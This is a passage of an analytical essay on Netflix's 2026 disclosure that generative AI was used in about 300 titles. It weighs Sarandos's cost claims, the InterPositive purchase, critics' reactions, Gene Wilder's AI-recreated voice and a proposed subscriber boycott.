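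POV Magazine thought Sarandos's enthusiasm for such footage raised great concerns for the future of documentaries. *The American Experiment* is a fairly mild case, because film cameras didn't exist in 1776 and no sensible viewer will mistake its battles for archive film. Viewers may still assume that a historian checked the uniforms and terrain, as one might have for a conventional re-enactment. The risk of confusion would be much greater in a documentary about the 1970s, where generated shots could look the same as the real ones beside them.

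In the letter, Netflix gave viewing figures for more than a dozen other titles but not for any of the three. The examples may be evidence that the tools work in production, but not that audiences liked the results.

### Seventeen minutes of *The American Experiment*

Sarandos gave the only figures for a single production on the earnings call. He said that *The American Experiment* contains 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", and that its makers produced it "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options".

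The 17 minutes of footage make up about 4.5% of the series. Netflix's viewing page, *The American Experiment* (2026), lists five episodes of 79, 68, 74, 72 and 87 minutes, a total of 380 minutes. Sarandos did not say how the footage was spread over the episodes, so one of them may contain most of it.

"AI-enhanced" is also a loose term. It could describe a shot generated entirely by software or one with real actors in front of a generated army. The wording of Gerut's headline, that AI was used "to produce" 17 minutes, is a little stronger than what Sarandos said. If some of the 17 minutes consist mainly of filmed material, the fully generated share of the series is below 4.5%. The figure also excludes any AI used in planning, which never reaches the screen.

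The claim about cost is much harder to convert into a dollar amount because Netflix has not published the budget of the series or the cost of these 17 minutes. If AI halved the cost, Netflix would have saved $1 million if the older method cost $2 million, or $100,000 if it cost $200,000. Both hypothetical examples fit what Sarandos said.

Sarandos also did not specify what he was comparing the AI footage with. He spoke only of "previous options", which POV Magazine took to mean dramatic re-creation or animation. Filming a battle with several hundred extras, horses and period uniforms costs far more than animating it, so a comparison with filming would show a bigger saving. The saving also depends on whether the cost of the AI footage includes developing the tools or only using them.

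"Twice as fast" is similarly unclear. It might mean that the footage was ready in half as many weeks, or that it took half as many hours of work. A bigger team can shorten the schedule without reducing the hours. The number of hours matters more to effects artists, and if wages make up much of the bill, the claim of half the cost suggests that at least some paid hours were cut.

Sarandos's own defence of the technology raises a further difficulty. He said that AI had let the makers expand the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible", and that in many cases productions would have left out such shots because they lacked the money or the time. A production that pays for an AI battle it would otherwise have left out has spent more, though it may have spent the money well. Sarandos may have had in mind some shots that AI made cheaper and others that it made possible, but he did not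 say how the 17 minutes divide between the two.

There is no way to calculate a total saving for *The American Experiment*, let alone for 300 titles. Even if Netflix published the budget, multiplying the result by 300 would be wrong, because executives choose their best examples for earnings calls and the other 299 or so titles may have used AI for much less. The claim of a twofold gain over 17 minutes of footage is easier to believe than Sarandos's claim that AI was ten times faster on a single sequence of *El Eternauta*, though Netflix is the only source for both.

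### Sarandos's defence

AI in production came up only once on the call, in the second-to-last question. Sean Diffley, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked what Netflix had learned from InterPositive and whether AI could affect its content budget of about $20 billion. He also asked whether Netflix was more likely to put any savings into "more content and better compensating talent".

After discussing Netflix's tools and the 300 titles, Sarandos said that "movies are being made by people who make movies" and that AI gives them better tools. He said that it takes great artists to make something great and that AI is not changing that. His examples were mostly of preparation, including set references, pre-visualization, planning shots and preparing sequences, but he also mentioned visual effects.

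This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI generated the 300 films without people. *Brasil 70* supports it, since 3,000 people and 1,200 local vendors worked on the production, according to Netflix's *Made in Brazil* (2026). But most critics worried that fewer people would work on films, and a film with a director, a cast and a much smaller effects team can still be "made by people who make movies". The 3,000 figure doesn't show whether AI reduced hiring, because nobody knows how many people Netflix would have hired without the tools. Engadget similarly wrote that a useful tool for skilled creators should not replace whole teams.

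Sarandos said that the savings "will likely be reinvested into more content on the service". He answered the part of Diffley's question about more content but not the part about better pay. His answer was a forecast rather than a commitment, and because Netflix does not publish its savings from AI, investors and workers will not be able to check whether it reinvests them.

Still, the forecast is plausible. According to Gerut, Netflix's spending on programming rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and may reach $20 billion in 2026. Sarandos told the analysts that content expense would grow by about 10% in 2026, compared with an average of 8% over the previous five years. Netflix would not be planning for that growth if it wanted to use AI to shrink its programming budget.

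But Netflix also expected revenue to grow by 13% to 14%, and Sarandos said that the company deliberately grows content spending more slowly than revenue. It forecast an operating margin of 31.5% for the year, up from 29.5% in 2025. Programming is therefore taking a smaller share of revenue, with or without AI. Even if some savings became profit, total spending on programming could still rise, and Sarandos's statement would appear true to outsiders.

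"More content" also need not mean more work for the people whose work AI has made cheaper. Netflix's programming now includes live sport, video podcasts and shows by online creators, and live programming alone takes just over 5% of its content spending. If a production saves money on a crowd scene and Netflix spends it on the rights to a boxing match, the money goes back into content but not to compositors. They may well get some of it back if Netflix spends it on another historical drama.

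### InterPositive

Diffley had asked about InterPositive because it was Netflix's largest known investment in AI for production. Netflix announced the purchase on 5 March 2026, and Ben Affleck, the founder, became a senior adviser. The whole team moved to Netflix. It had about a dozen people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026).

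InterPositive's tools work on footage that a production has already shot. They can adjust colours, add visual effects and reframe shots. Another use is filling in the missing shots that Affleck talked about. If a director discovers during editing that a conversation needs a wider view of one actor, the usual choices are to reshoot or to edit around the gap. A tool like this could build the wider view from the existing footage. Bloomberg reported that the technology Netflix bought was designed for post-production, not for creating a film from scratch.

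That fits the letter's statement about where most GenAI work was happening, but it does not mean that InterPositive did the GenAI work on the 300 titles. Netflix had owned the company for only about four months. Sarandos said it was still "early days" for InterPositive, then mentioned Netflix's other tools. He did not name any production that had used it.

In the March announcement, Netflix made broader promises than Sarandos did in July. Elizabeth Stone, its chief product and technology officer, said that innovation should "empower storytellers, not replace them". Bela Bajaria, the chief content officer, said that new tools should not replace the work of "writers, directors, actors, and crews", a group that includes people well below the director. Neither executive explained how the promise would apply when a tool does in an afternoon what a crew member used to do in a week. Affleck said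 that the developers had built in restraints to keep creative decisions with artists, but he did not describe the restraints.

Netflix did not disclose the price of InterPositive in March. Six days after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) cited unnamed people who knew the terms and said the price could reach $600 million. They said Netflix had paid a smaller amount in cash, and the owners would earn more if InterPositive met certain targets.

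Netflix's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 record an acquisition completed in March for about $587 million in cash, but they do not name the company. In July, news reports gave the same sum as the price of InterPositive, close to the maximum that Bloomberg had reported. It is unclear whether the $587 million includes the performance payments.

On 21 July, ABC Color's *Netflix compra la empresa de IA del actor Ben Affleck* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, reported that Netflix had made its purchase of Ben Affleck's AI company official for $587 million. TechRadar's *Netflix shows its love for AI once again* said Netflix had "now" completed the deal, but noted that the acquisition dated from March. Because these reports appeared within days of the 300 figure, some readers could easily have thought that Netflix had just bought another AI company.

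The $587 million price is very high for a dozen employees, at nearly $50 million each, but it is small relative to Netflix's programming budget. If Netflix spends $20 billion a year on programming, the price is about 3% of that, and tools that cut programming costs by 1% would pay for the purchase in roughly three years. This rough estimate ignores the cost of running and improving the tools. It suggests why Netflix might pay so much for software that handles unglamorous jobs like lighting and missing shots, as long as it can use the software on hundreds of productions.

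## How critics and subscribers reacted in the first days

Journalists soon began responding to Netflix's July investor letter as subscribers. In TechRadar's *Netflix has admitted to using AI on '300 movies and shows'* (17 July 2026), the entertainment writer Lucy Buglass said she had never been more disappointed. She was already unhappy that Netflix kept cancelling series early, most recently *The Boroughs* after one season. She wrote that the AI news filled her with despair and was the kind of thing that would make her favour other streaming services.

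Her colleague Rowan Davies went further in a TechRadar column on 20 July, writing that Netflix's purchase of InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI company, had given him "another reason to cancel my subscription". He also complained about cancelled shows, "tacky" reality series and a plan to bring in videos from online outlets, so AI would be only one of the causes if he did cancel.

Switching services may not help Buglass avoid AI for long. eWeek's *Netflix Says AI Was Used Across 300 Releases This Year* (2026) argued that if the tools keep cutting costs, competing services may face pressure to adopt them too.

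Davies wrote that Reddit had been "flooded with concerns", but he quoted only one user, from a forum about future technology. The user pointed out that post-production and visual effects departments are major employers, called deals like the InterPositive purchase "literally just a mass layoff", and added, "We do not want this. Humans are artists". eWeek also mentioned a TechRadar poll in which most respondents disapproved of Netflix's direction. A few comments selected by a journalist and a poll of readers who chose to vote do not measure what subscribers think. People who don't mind AI have little reason to post about it, and some people who post may not subscribe to Netflix.

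Other coverage was calm. Engadget was not surprised by the figure, since Netflix had always been open about its interest in AI. TechRadar and Stuff both wrote that Netflix had "admitted" using AI, and Buglass wrote that the website Kotaku had "obtained" the letter, which Netflix had in fact published. The wording made a routine investor update sound like a leak, although the update was probably news to most subscribers, who don't read shareholder letters.

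### Quality

Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films* (2026) told readers to brace themselves for "slopageddon". Stuff South Africa (2026) doubted Netflix's claim of "higher quality" because it thought Netflix's programmes had been getting worse since the company dropped the series *1899* and kept making *The Witcher*. But executives chose which series to fund, including *The Boroughs*, so those choices are poor evidence about AI.

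Film Stories also said there was a high chance that subscribers had already seen generative AI on Netflix without noticing. This weakens the joke about slop, because AI footage has to be at least competent to go unnoticed.

Viewers do notice when the software fails. Before the July disclosure, the culture site Blavity described a high-definition version of the 1980s sitcom *A Different World* on Netflix with twisted faces, backgrounds like watercolours and garbled lettering. Blavity blamed generative AI. The episodes looked fine on a phone but not on a television. Reworking old video differs from adding a crowd to new footage, but the case shows that bad AI images can get past the people meant to check them.

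Chris Smith took a stricter view in Stuff's *Netflix used Gen AI in making 300 titles this year* (2026). Netflix had said that some productions would have had to leave out important shots without AI, and Smith would have preferred that. This is a coherent preference, and plenty of good historical dramas show very little of their battles. Leaving out the shots would be harder in *Brasil 70*, because a World Cup final needs a crowd to be believable.

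A crowd scene can also work without a real crowd. Stephen Regelous wrote the program Massive to create the armies in Peter Jackson's *The Lord of the Rings* films, the first of which came out in 2001. The Mill later used the program for its stadium commercial. Audiences have been watching software-generated crowds for about 25 years, mostly without complaint. Stuff South Africa conceded that AI crowds are not "the end of the world".

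The Massive precedent is a good reply to people who dislike artificial crowds, but not to those worried about artists' jobs or the use of their work as training data. Artists using Massive still had to design the figures and decide how they would behave, while an image generator is trained on other people's pictures to reproduce what a crowd looks like.

Smith and Stuff South Africa were more worried about how Netflix might use AI in the future. Smith wondered whether Netflix would offer entirely AI-generated programmes by the end of the decade, and Stuff South Africa asked about AI actors and scripts. Smith overstated Netflix's current use of AI by writing that the 300 titles "often" used it for "outright content generation", which Netflix had not said. Smith's question about the future is reasonable, though, given Netflix's plans for INKubator, its AI animation unit.

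### Jobs and cost

Taken literally, the Reddit user's comment about the InterPositive deal was wrong, because Netflix took on the company's whole team. But the user was right that post-production employs many people, and the comment makes more sense as a prediction that effects companies will need fewer artists.

Smith noted that Netflix had not mentioned how much it saved by not paying professionals to create the same material. In August, POV Magazine asked how many people Netflix had cut from the process to save money. It thought Netflix was protecting directors and producers, at least for now, but not compositors or visual researchers, the people who search archives for pictures and footage. Visual researchers rarely come up in arguments about AI-generated crowds, but a documentary that generates an image of a harbour in 1770 may no longer need them to find an engraving.

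Netflix's best reply, reported by Fortune, is Ted Sarandos's point that some productions could not have made these shots without AI. Nobody loses work on such a shot, and the artist who supervises the AI version gains some. But the reply does not apply to productions that could have paid for traditional methods.

Some critics objected to cost-cutting as a motive. Film Stories expected companies that chase constant growth to keep finding ways to "cut corners using AI". Stuff South Africa asked what Netflix would do the next time it needed to reduce costs, and what subscribers would then be paying for beyond "a few servers and a decent app".

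POV Magazine went too far when it said that AI had offered the medium nothing beyond cost-cutting, because lower costs can change what a director is able to show. Film producers have always looked for cheaper ways to get a shot, and there is little wrong with that in itself. A cheaper crowd scene can let a small production attempt something ambitious, and two of Netflix's three examples came from India and Brazil, where budgets tend to be smaller than in Hollywood. The complaint about who benefits from the savings is stronger. Netflix said it would probably spend them on more programmes, but it did not offer subscribers a lower price, and a subscriber who wants fewer and better series gains little from a larger catalogue.

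### Viewers' demands for labels

Many subscribers learned from the news that they might already have watched AI-generated images. Spilde (2026) made this the main point of the introduction to *Netflix is turning your brain to mush*, a commentary Salon published on 23 July. eWeek warned that viewers might never know where the AI in a series begins or ends, and expected they would want to be told when it has "materially shaped" what they are watching.

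POV Magazine suspected that the silence was deliberate, and that Netflix was "soft launching" AI by mixing brief generated shots with real interviews so that viewers would get used to it without noticing. Netflix's habit of disclosing AI after release fits this reading, but it would also make sense if Netflix regards AI as one more effects tool and sees no reason to announce it.

Studios don't put a notice on every film with a digital crowd, so it is fair to ask why AI needs one. Viewers would also learn very little from a label that covered any use of AI. eWeek's word "materially" avoids this problem, but somebody would have to decide what is material. Blavity had recommended nearly the opposite of labelling, arguing that AI works best when filmmakers hide it so well that nobody can tell.

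Netflix has shown that a specific label is practical. Its documentary about Gabby Petito, a murder victim, opened with a notice that the makers had recreated her voice with technology. A similar line could tell viewers that some battle scenes in a history series are AI-generated.

Being open about its use of AI also exposes the company to criticism, though. Netflix announced its AI version of Gene Wilder's voice 12 weeks before the series came out, and people objected within hours.

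### Gene Wilder's voice

On 30 June, 16 days before the shareholder letter, Netflix released a trailer for *Wonka's The Golden Ticket*, a reality competition based on Roald Dahl's *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Twelve ticket winners and their partners face challenges in a version of Willy Wonka's factory. The trailer's narrator sounds like Gene Wilder, who played Wonka in the 1971 film and died in 2016. *Netflix Facing Wonka Reality Show Backlash After Using AI* (Howard, 2026) reports that Netflix worked with the AI audio company ElevenLabs to recreate his voice.

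When the series premiered on 23 September, an AI recreation of Gene Wilder's voice was its all-knowing narrator and explained the rules of the game, according to Boyd (2026) in *Why Wonka's The Golden Ticket recreated Gene Wilder's voice with AI*.

Wilder's estate agreed to this. Netflix's *Wonka's The Golden Ticket Opens the Chocolate Factory for New Competition Series* (2026) mentions the consent and quotes his widow, Karen Wilder, who was "delighted" that the series celebrated the warmth and imagination he had brought to the role. Her statement does not mention AI or the voice, so it does not explain why the estate allowed this use.

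Wilder never gave permission, as Boyd stressed. He could hardly have done so, because convincing voice copies were not widely available when he died. The closest thing to his own opinion is an interview from 2005, the year of Tim Burton's film with Johnny Depp as Wonka. Ring (2026), in *Netflix's new Wonka show uses an AI Gene Wilder voice*, recalled that Wilder had disliked the idea of Wonka remakes and felt they were "all about the money". A game show is not a remake, and he may have seen a tribute to his own performance differently, but nothing in the interview suggests that he would have been keen. His widow's judgement deserves some weight because she knew him far better than the people arguing about it online.

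Most of the posts Howard collected were hostile. One person found it creepy to use dead people's voices, and another said everyone would have called it horrific five years earlier. Jackson Rathbone, an actor in the *Twilight* films, rewrote the Oompa Loompa song as a warning about dying without a will. Someone replied that Karen Wilder's approval was good enough, adding, "He loved his wife." That reply is a better argument than Rathbone's joke because Netflix did ask the people who control Wilder's estate, but whether their permission is enough is a harder question.

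Other critics thought the voice was bad. One X user quoted in TheWrap's *Netflix Recreates Gene Wilder's Voice With AI for 'Willy Wonka' Competition Series* (2026) said it sounded like every other robotic AI voice and told Netflix to "Just hire someone". Trent Cannon, writing for the pop culture site Popverse, thought the AI Wilder sounded bored, called the result "digital necromancy", and pointed out that voice artists could have imitated Wilder. Gizmodo loved the look of the factory but found the voice off-putting even with the estate's full consent. At TechRadar, Davies called it distasteful, and Buglass quoted a colleague, Lance Ulanoff, who thought Netflix had gone "too far".

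Hiring an impressionist would have been simple and would have given a performer some work, but Wilder would not have agreed to that either. So anyone who would accept an impressionist must object to more than the lack of his permission. They may care about the lost job, or feel that a person's imitation is openly an imitation, while a copy built to reproduce his voice comes closer to being passed off as him.

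A digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness, raises different questions from an enhanced crowd. A generated spectator in *Brasil 70* isn't meant to be anyone in particular, so a badly made face weakens the shot but doesn't misrepresent a real person. Wilder's voice is useful to Netflix only because people recognise it as his. The replica speaks lines he never read in a tone he never chose, and viewers who find the narration dull may associate the dullness with him. A living actor can read the script and refuse. Rusty Goffe, who played an Oompa Loompa in the 1971 film, could decide for himself and chose to return for the Netflix series.

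Although the AI version of the late Gabby Petito's voice read from her own journal and messages, her mother still found it "a little off" and hard to hear, Blavity reported. Her stepfather said he got upset whether the voice was AI or real, so some of the distress came from grief rather than the technology. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected that Petito's voice had been "taken away against her will".

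### Reviews of *The American Experiment*

Critics reviewed *The American Experiment* in late June, about three weeks before Netflix revealed that it contained 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. They therefore judged the series without knowing about the AI, and their reviews were fairly positive. MediaPost's *TV History Docs Forget That Living In America Is Fun* called it "sumptuous" and beautifully photographed. Carol Midgley of The Times thought the battle scenes were brilliant, according to a summary in The Week's *The American Experiment: a star-studded history lesson* (2026). *Freedom* (2026), published by In The Seats, found the series "quite passable" and said the re-enactments reminded viewers of the brutality of revolution.

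The complaints were about things other than generative AI. Lucy Mangan of The Guardian found the series so carefully balanced that she compared watching it to drinking a kale smoothie. Broadcast reprinted the passage in *It feels like the televisual equivalent of consuming a kale smoothie*.

These reviews are some of the best evidence against the charge that AI images are always slop. But Netflix has not said which battle shots used AI, so Midgley may have been admiring conventional ones. In The Seats based its review on only two of the five episodes.

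Another series about the same revolution, made with generative AI, got a much worse reception. The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky's On This Day … 1776* described it as made for viewers with "radically lowered expectations". AI may work better for 17 minutes than for a whole programme, or critics may be harsher when they know AI was used. The two cases can't distinguish between these explanations.

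Good reviews also leave open whether invented images belong in a documentary. POV Magazine asked how a generated picture could count as documentation, and Stuff South Africa wrote that if Netflix must use AI, it should use it in fiction. One reply is that documentaries have long used actors and animation, and Martin Sheen dressed as George Washington is no more a record of 1776 than a generated battle is. POV Magazine anticipated this argument and accepted animated documentaries such as Chris Landreth's *Ryan*, an Oscar-winning short about a troubled animator, because their images come from human work and often express somebody's experience.

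That is a reason to value *Ryan* as art, but drawing a battle by hand doesn't make the picture more accurate. Its value as evidence depends on whether somebody checked it against historical sources and whether viewers can tell that it is an illustration. An illustrator can explain where the design of a soldier's coat came from, but an image generator fills in whatever looks plausible, so somebody has to check the image afterwards.

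Historians would be the best judges of the AI footage, but they have said little about it in public. Joanne Freeman and Sara Georgini, who both study the founding period, appeared with the director at a screening in Washington, according to Netflix. Neither seems to have published an assessment of the AI-generated battle scenes.

POV Magazine noted that *The American Experiment* and *Brasil 70* drew less criticism than two earlier documentaries, *Roadrunner* and *What Jennifer Did*, whose AI material audiences had found deceptive. It concluded that attitudes had changed over the past year. The subject matter may explain more of the difference. *Roadrunner* imitated the voice of the chef Anthony Bourdain three years after his death, and *What Jennifer Did* was about a living woman convicted of murder, while nobody alive remembers the soldiers of 1776 shown in *The American Experiment*. The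 anger over Wilder's voice suggests that people still object strongly when AI imitates somebody they know.

The argument resumed in October with *14th*, Ava DuVernay's Netflix documentary about the Fourteenth Amendment, in which she used AI to make people in old photographs move. In The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won't let the dead rest* (2026), Monica Castillo wrote that animating the dead has a ghoulish effect, with or without permission, and argued that DuVernay could have hired actors or left the photographs alone. DuVernay defended the choice by saying that AI brought people "closer to that time in history", according to The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026).

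The evidence problem is more serious in *14th* than in *The American Experiment*, because *14th* alters a real record by adding movements that no camera captured, whereas the generated battle fills a gap where no film exists. But Castillo did not reject every use of AI in documentaries. She contrasted these films with *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), whose filmmakers hid queer people from a homophobic regime by replacing their faces with those of activists.

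## Creative Bloq's case for a boycott

On 25 July 2026, nine days after Netflix's shareholder letter, Creative Bloq published *Hate generative AI?* by Tom May, a freelance journalist and former associate editor of the site. May turned complaints like those in TechRadar's columns into a general argument for cancelling Netflix. He asked readers who grumble about AI slop why they were still paying for the service every month. The site covers art and design, so many of its readers probably earn their living from the kind of work that image generators imitate.

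May began with the figure of roughly 300 titles, which Netflix itself had published. Netflix calls AI a tool for artists, but May pointed out that its executives were talking to investors, and he wrote that they kept using the word "cost" rather than "vision". He then told readers they no longer need Netflix and recommended Apple TV for *Severance*, *Slow Horses* and *Bad Sisters*, Paramount+ for *Star Trek*, and Disney+ for *Paradise* and *The Testaments*. He admitted that none of these services is "spotless" on AI, but said none had announced a number anywhere near 300. Finally, he cited Netflix's cancelled series and its AI version of Gene Wilder's voice.

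In the headline, it is "maybe" time to boycott Netflix, but in the last paragraph May calls the case for cancelling "clear", despite having conceded that the alternatives use AI too. Editors often write headlines, so he may not have chosen the word "maybe", or the word "boycott", which appears only there. May tells readers to watch television elsewhere, but dropping Netflix because Apple TV has better dramas isn't a boycott, which is a refusal to buy from a company in order to punish it or change what it does.

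May's opening question also implies that anyone who hates AI and keeps paying is inconsistent. Some are, but a subscription covers a whole catalogue, most of it older than these tools, and is often shared by a household. Netflix has about 330 million subscribing households and an audience approaching one billion, or roughly three viewers per subscription, so a person who can't stand generated crowds may share the account with two others who haven't noticed them.

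### May's 2025 column

May wrote the 2026 article for people who already dislike generative AI and made little attempt to persuade anyone else. He had given his reasons a year earlier in another Creative Bloq column, about the collapsing building in *El Eternauta*. He was "devastated", partly for the artists and partly as a viewer. He expected visual effects to become more alike as productions relied on the same software trained on the same data, and he thought the quirks that distinguish effects studios would disappear.

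May also argued that a company that can generate a collapse in a tenth of the time doesn't need nine-tenths of the people. This oversimplifies, because the tenfold figure was Ted Sarandos's estimate for one sequence, and a studio that can make shots more cheaply may order more of them. But May was right that "better tools" is no answer to someone who expects to lose work to them.

Sarandos had said that the conventional version of the shot wasn't feasible on the show's budget. May's best point was his reply that Netflix had just reported $11 billion in quarterly revenue, so it could afford proper effects and was choosing not to pay for them. Netflix decides how much to spend on the series it commissions, so it had a large part in setting the limit Sarandos cited. This weakens the claim that AI took no work from anyone on *El Eternauta*, but doesn't refute it, because Netflix might well have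 refused to raise the budget, and the makers would then have cut the shot.

May also predicted that cheap effects would reduce viewing and revenue. A year later, Netflix reported that quarterly revenue had grown by 13%, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because revenue also depends on prices and advertising.

His 2025 column didn't ask anyone to cancel Netflix. By July 2026 the company had gone from disclosing generative AI in one sequence to disclosing it in 300 titles, which is a fair reason to go further. But the later article leaves out nearly everything he had said about artists' jobs and the look of the pictures, so the 2025 column explains the reasons for a boycott more fully.

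### "Cost" and "vision"

Netflix's statements that day only partly support May's claim about the two words. According to the transcript of the earnings call, Sarandos said "cost" twice in his answer about AI and "visions" once, when he promised creators better tools to bring their visions to life. He said "tools" six times. The question, from Morgan Stanley analyst Sean Diffley, contained "cost" once. In Netflix's shareholder letter, the paragraph on AI in production uses "cost" once and doesn't use "vision". Across Sarandos's answer and that paragraph, "cost" appears three times and "vision" once, so "cost" was more common but wasn't repeated "again and again".

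May was still broadly right about the emphasis. Sarandos also talked about shots that productions could not "afford" and about getting more from every dollar. He mentioned speed more often than cost, but faster work is usually cheaper when a production pays people by the day. The business press took the same message from the call, and Fortune led with the documentary footage made twice as fast at half the cost. But Diffley had asked about savings, so Sarandos almost had to mention them.

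May went further when he wrote that no rival had boasted so nakedly about AI shortcuts as "the engine of future growth", but Netflix gave AI a much smaller part in its growth plan than "engine" suggests. In the letter, it attributed its expected growth to new members, higher prices and advertising. Sarandos did say that savings from AI would pay for more programmes, which would increase engagement and, in turn, revenue and profit.

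### Would switching avoid generative AI?

Within two weeks of May's article, Disney was making much the same pitch as Netflix. On 5 August its chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, told investors that AI lets its teams work "faster and smarter", particularly in pre- and post-production, according to Disney's own account (Disney, 2026). He said this efficiency "matters financially, too" because it frees up money for new content, among other things. Sarandos had made the same promise to reinvest. D'Amaro added that the creative process would always be "human-centered, artist-driven, and creator-led", and that AI doesn't replace storytellers. May could not have known about these remarks in July, but they undercut most of the contrast he drew between Netflix and Disney.

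Diffley questioned Disney too, asking whether AI was saving money in filmmaking or mainly speeding it up, according to AllEars' *3 Ways AI Is Quietly Changing Disney* (2026). D'Amaro also said AI would let Disney show more of its films in 3D, Mickey Visit's *Disney’s New CEO Gives Specifics on Use of AI* reported.

Disney has also been looking for AI tools outside the company. On 31 July it picked Promise for its programme for growing businesses, according to Blog Mickey's *D’Amaro Details How AI Is Reshaping Disney Theme Park Attractions* (2026). Promise is a studio that builds generative AI into film, series and effects production. The National CIO Review's *Disney Accelerates Streaming Growth With AI and Unified Platforms* reports that early in 2026 Disney executives told investors about a new licensing agreement with OpenAI to introduce short AI-generated videos. It is unclear what happened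 to that plan after OpenAI scrapped Sora, its video project.

Paramount's enthusiasm for generative AI goes back further. In July 2024, David Ellison, who now runs the company, told investors it would continue using the technology to boost efficiency, Fortune (2024) reported. A year later he said Paramount would embrace AI as a tool for creators, according to TheWrap's *New Paramount Speaks*. In a letter quoted on leaf.dance, he promised to bring technology such as AI-assisted localization, which adapts programmes for viewers in other languages, into "every aspect of our work".

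When Diffley asked about AI on Paramount's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 4 August, Ellison again called it a tool for storytellers, "not a replacement for them". He also said Paramount had been early to defend its copyrights against AI models that infringed them. This may appeal to subscribers who object mainly to training data, but Paramount was protecting material it owns, which isn't the same as protecting the artists who made it.

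Paramount's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains that quarter's shareholder letter, reports that most of the company's workforce uses AI tools. The examples are mostly office software and streaming engineering, and the letter gives no number of films or series made with generative AI. May's comparison is flawed because a smaller company could use AI on everything it makes and still look restrained beside Netflix. According to the letter, Paramount expected to deliver more than 90 series and release 15 films in cinemas in 2026. If every one of them had used generative AI, the total would be a little over 100, still "nowhere near" Netflix's 300.

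Amazon MGM Studios has been open about wanting to cut costs with AI. It set up an internal unit called AI Studio to develop tools that would do this and speed up production, and planned to begin testing them with selected partners in March, according to *Amazon bets on AI studio to slash costs*. May didn't mention Amazon, but its plans leave fewer options for subscribers who want a large streaming company that doesn't use generative AI.

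Apple looks like the best choice on his list. Zack Van Amburg, one of its heads of video, said in late 2025 that humanity "needs to be at the centre" of everything the company does, as quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple TV leaders share insights on recent successes and future plans*. In February 2026 Apple released an advertisement made of photographs of actors, production crews and make-up artists on its sets. MacRumors' *'Humans of Apple TV'* (2026) presents the advertisement as a reminder, as AI spreads, that people make Apple's programmes.

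Neither the interview nor the advertisement commits Apple to avoiding generative AI. Apple doesn't appear to have said publicly whether its productions use it, and a series that employs many make-up artists can still have an AI-generated crowd in the background. Vince Gilligan's credit on *Pluribus*, "This show was made by humans", is clearer than anything Apple has said about its catalogue, but it covers only that series.

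Viewers who switch services may also still support companies that work with Netflix, because the services buy programmes from one another's studios. Paramount's letter lists *Little House on the Prairie*, which its CBS Studios makes for Netflix, and *Murderbot*, which it makes for Apple TV. Paramount's Skydance Animation made *Swapped*, which is on its way to becoming Netflix's second most viewed original animated film. Someone who leaves Netflix for Paramount+ is therefore paying one of Netflix's suppliers instead. The first example in May's complaint about cancelled shows is *The Boroughs*, a Duffer Brothers series. The letter names the brothers among the storytellers who have joined Paramount, where most of the staff use AI tools.

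The services also carry different programmes. The final season of *Outer Banks*, for example, is not on Disney+. Greg Peters, Netflix's co-chief executive, told analysts that its American subscribers pay less per hour of viewing than they would for comparable services, in some cases half as much. The cost per hour looks low when people leave a service on all evening, but it matters less to someone who watches one good series at a time. May's advice would be sound for that person even if Netflix did not use generative AI.

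Cancelling Netflix would therefore stop a subscriber's money from funding its AI work, but it wouldn't stop them from seeing generative AI in what they watch. Switching to Apple TV might reduce how much they see, though that is a guess based on Apple's tone. Dropping every service and buying DVDs, as the person in the LADbible article was considering, would be more reliable, at least with old films.

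### Punishing the company that published a number

May's comparison has a worse problem than company size, because he compared the services by the figures they had announced and only Netflix had announced one. If subscribers leave Netflix for companies that don't publish a figure, every streaming service will learn not to disclose its AI use. The public would then know less about AI in film and television than it did before the boycott. The boycott might also reward a rival that uses more AI than Netflix.

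Netflix could easily stop publishing the figure. It didn't need a boycott to cut back another disclosure. In the same July letter, it announced that it would publish its report on what members watch once a year instead of twice, and separately from its quarterly results, to keep attention on revenue and profit.

Netflix was boasting to investors about its use of generative AI, not admitting it to customers, and it named only three of the roughly 300 titles. The total does very little to help a subscriber avoid generated footage, so subscribers who want to do that would lose little if Netflix stopped publishing such totals. Journalists and unions would lose more, because they can at least use the total to ask for details.

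Executives also have other reasons to keep talking about AI. The same analyst asked Netflix, Paramount and Disney about it within three weeks, and a chief executive who refused to answer would look badly prepared. Executives are also speaking to filmmakers. The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026) reports that Sung Q Lee, Netflix's senior director of production for Asia-Pacific, told an industry panel at the Busan film festival in October that "about 300" Netflix titles had used AI. He gave the number despite eleven weeks of criticism since May's article.

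The A.V. Club noted that Netflix had not produced a list of titles. The article dated the 300 titles to the "past few years", but Netflix's letter had counted only those from 2026. If Lee was using the July figure, the public knew no more in October than it had in the summer.

The objection is right about May's version of the boycott, which counts the lack of a published number in a company's favour. It is much weaker against a boycott aimed at secrecy. Subscribers could ask every service which titles use generative AI and what for, and leave the ones that refuse to answer. Netflix would still be a target because it has not published that list, but so would Apple, which May's article presents most favourably.

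### What the boycott demands, and who organises it

May did not say what Netflix would have to do to win its subscribers back. If the demand is no generative AI at all, Netflix will almost certainly refuse, and most of his alternatives probably wouldn't meet that demand either. Labeling AI use would be much easier, since Netflix has already put a notice on its documentary about Gabby Petito. Labels would satisfy people who feel deceived, but they wouldn't help an effects artist who has lost work.

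A demand for consent could cover training software on artists' pictures or copying performers' voices. Wilder's estate agreed to the AI narration, so people boycotting over consent would have to explain why an estate's permission isn't enough. Job guarantees would help the people May worried about in 2025, but subscribers can't negotiate staffing levels by canceling.

German voice actors began a more precise boycott before the July disclosure. A spokesperson for their association, VDS, told Reuters that they were refusing to work for Netflix over a contract clause that lets it use their recordings to train AI, according to Nation.Africa's *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI clause*. Because they object to one clause, it is clear what Netflix would have to change to end the boycott. They also have more leverage than a single subscriber usually does, because Netflix needs their work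 and can't quickly replace it.

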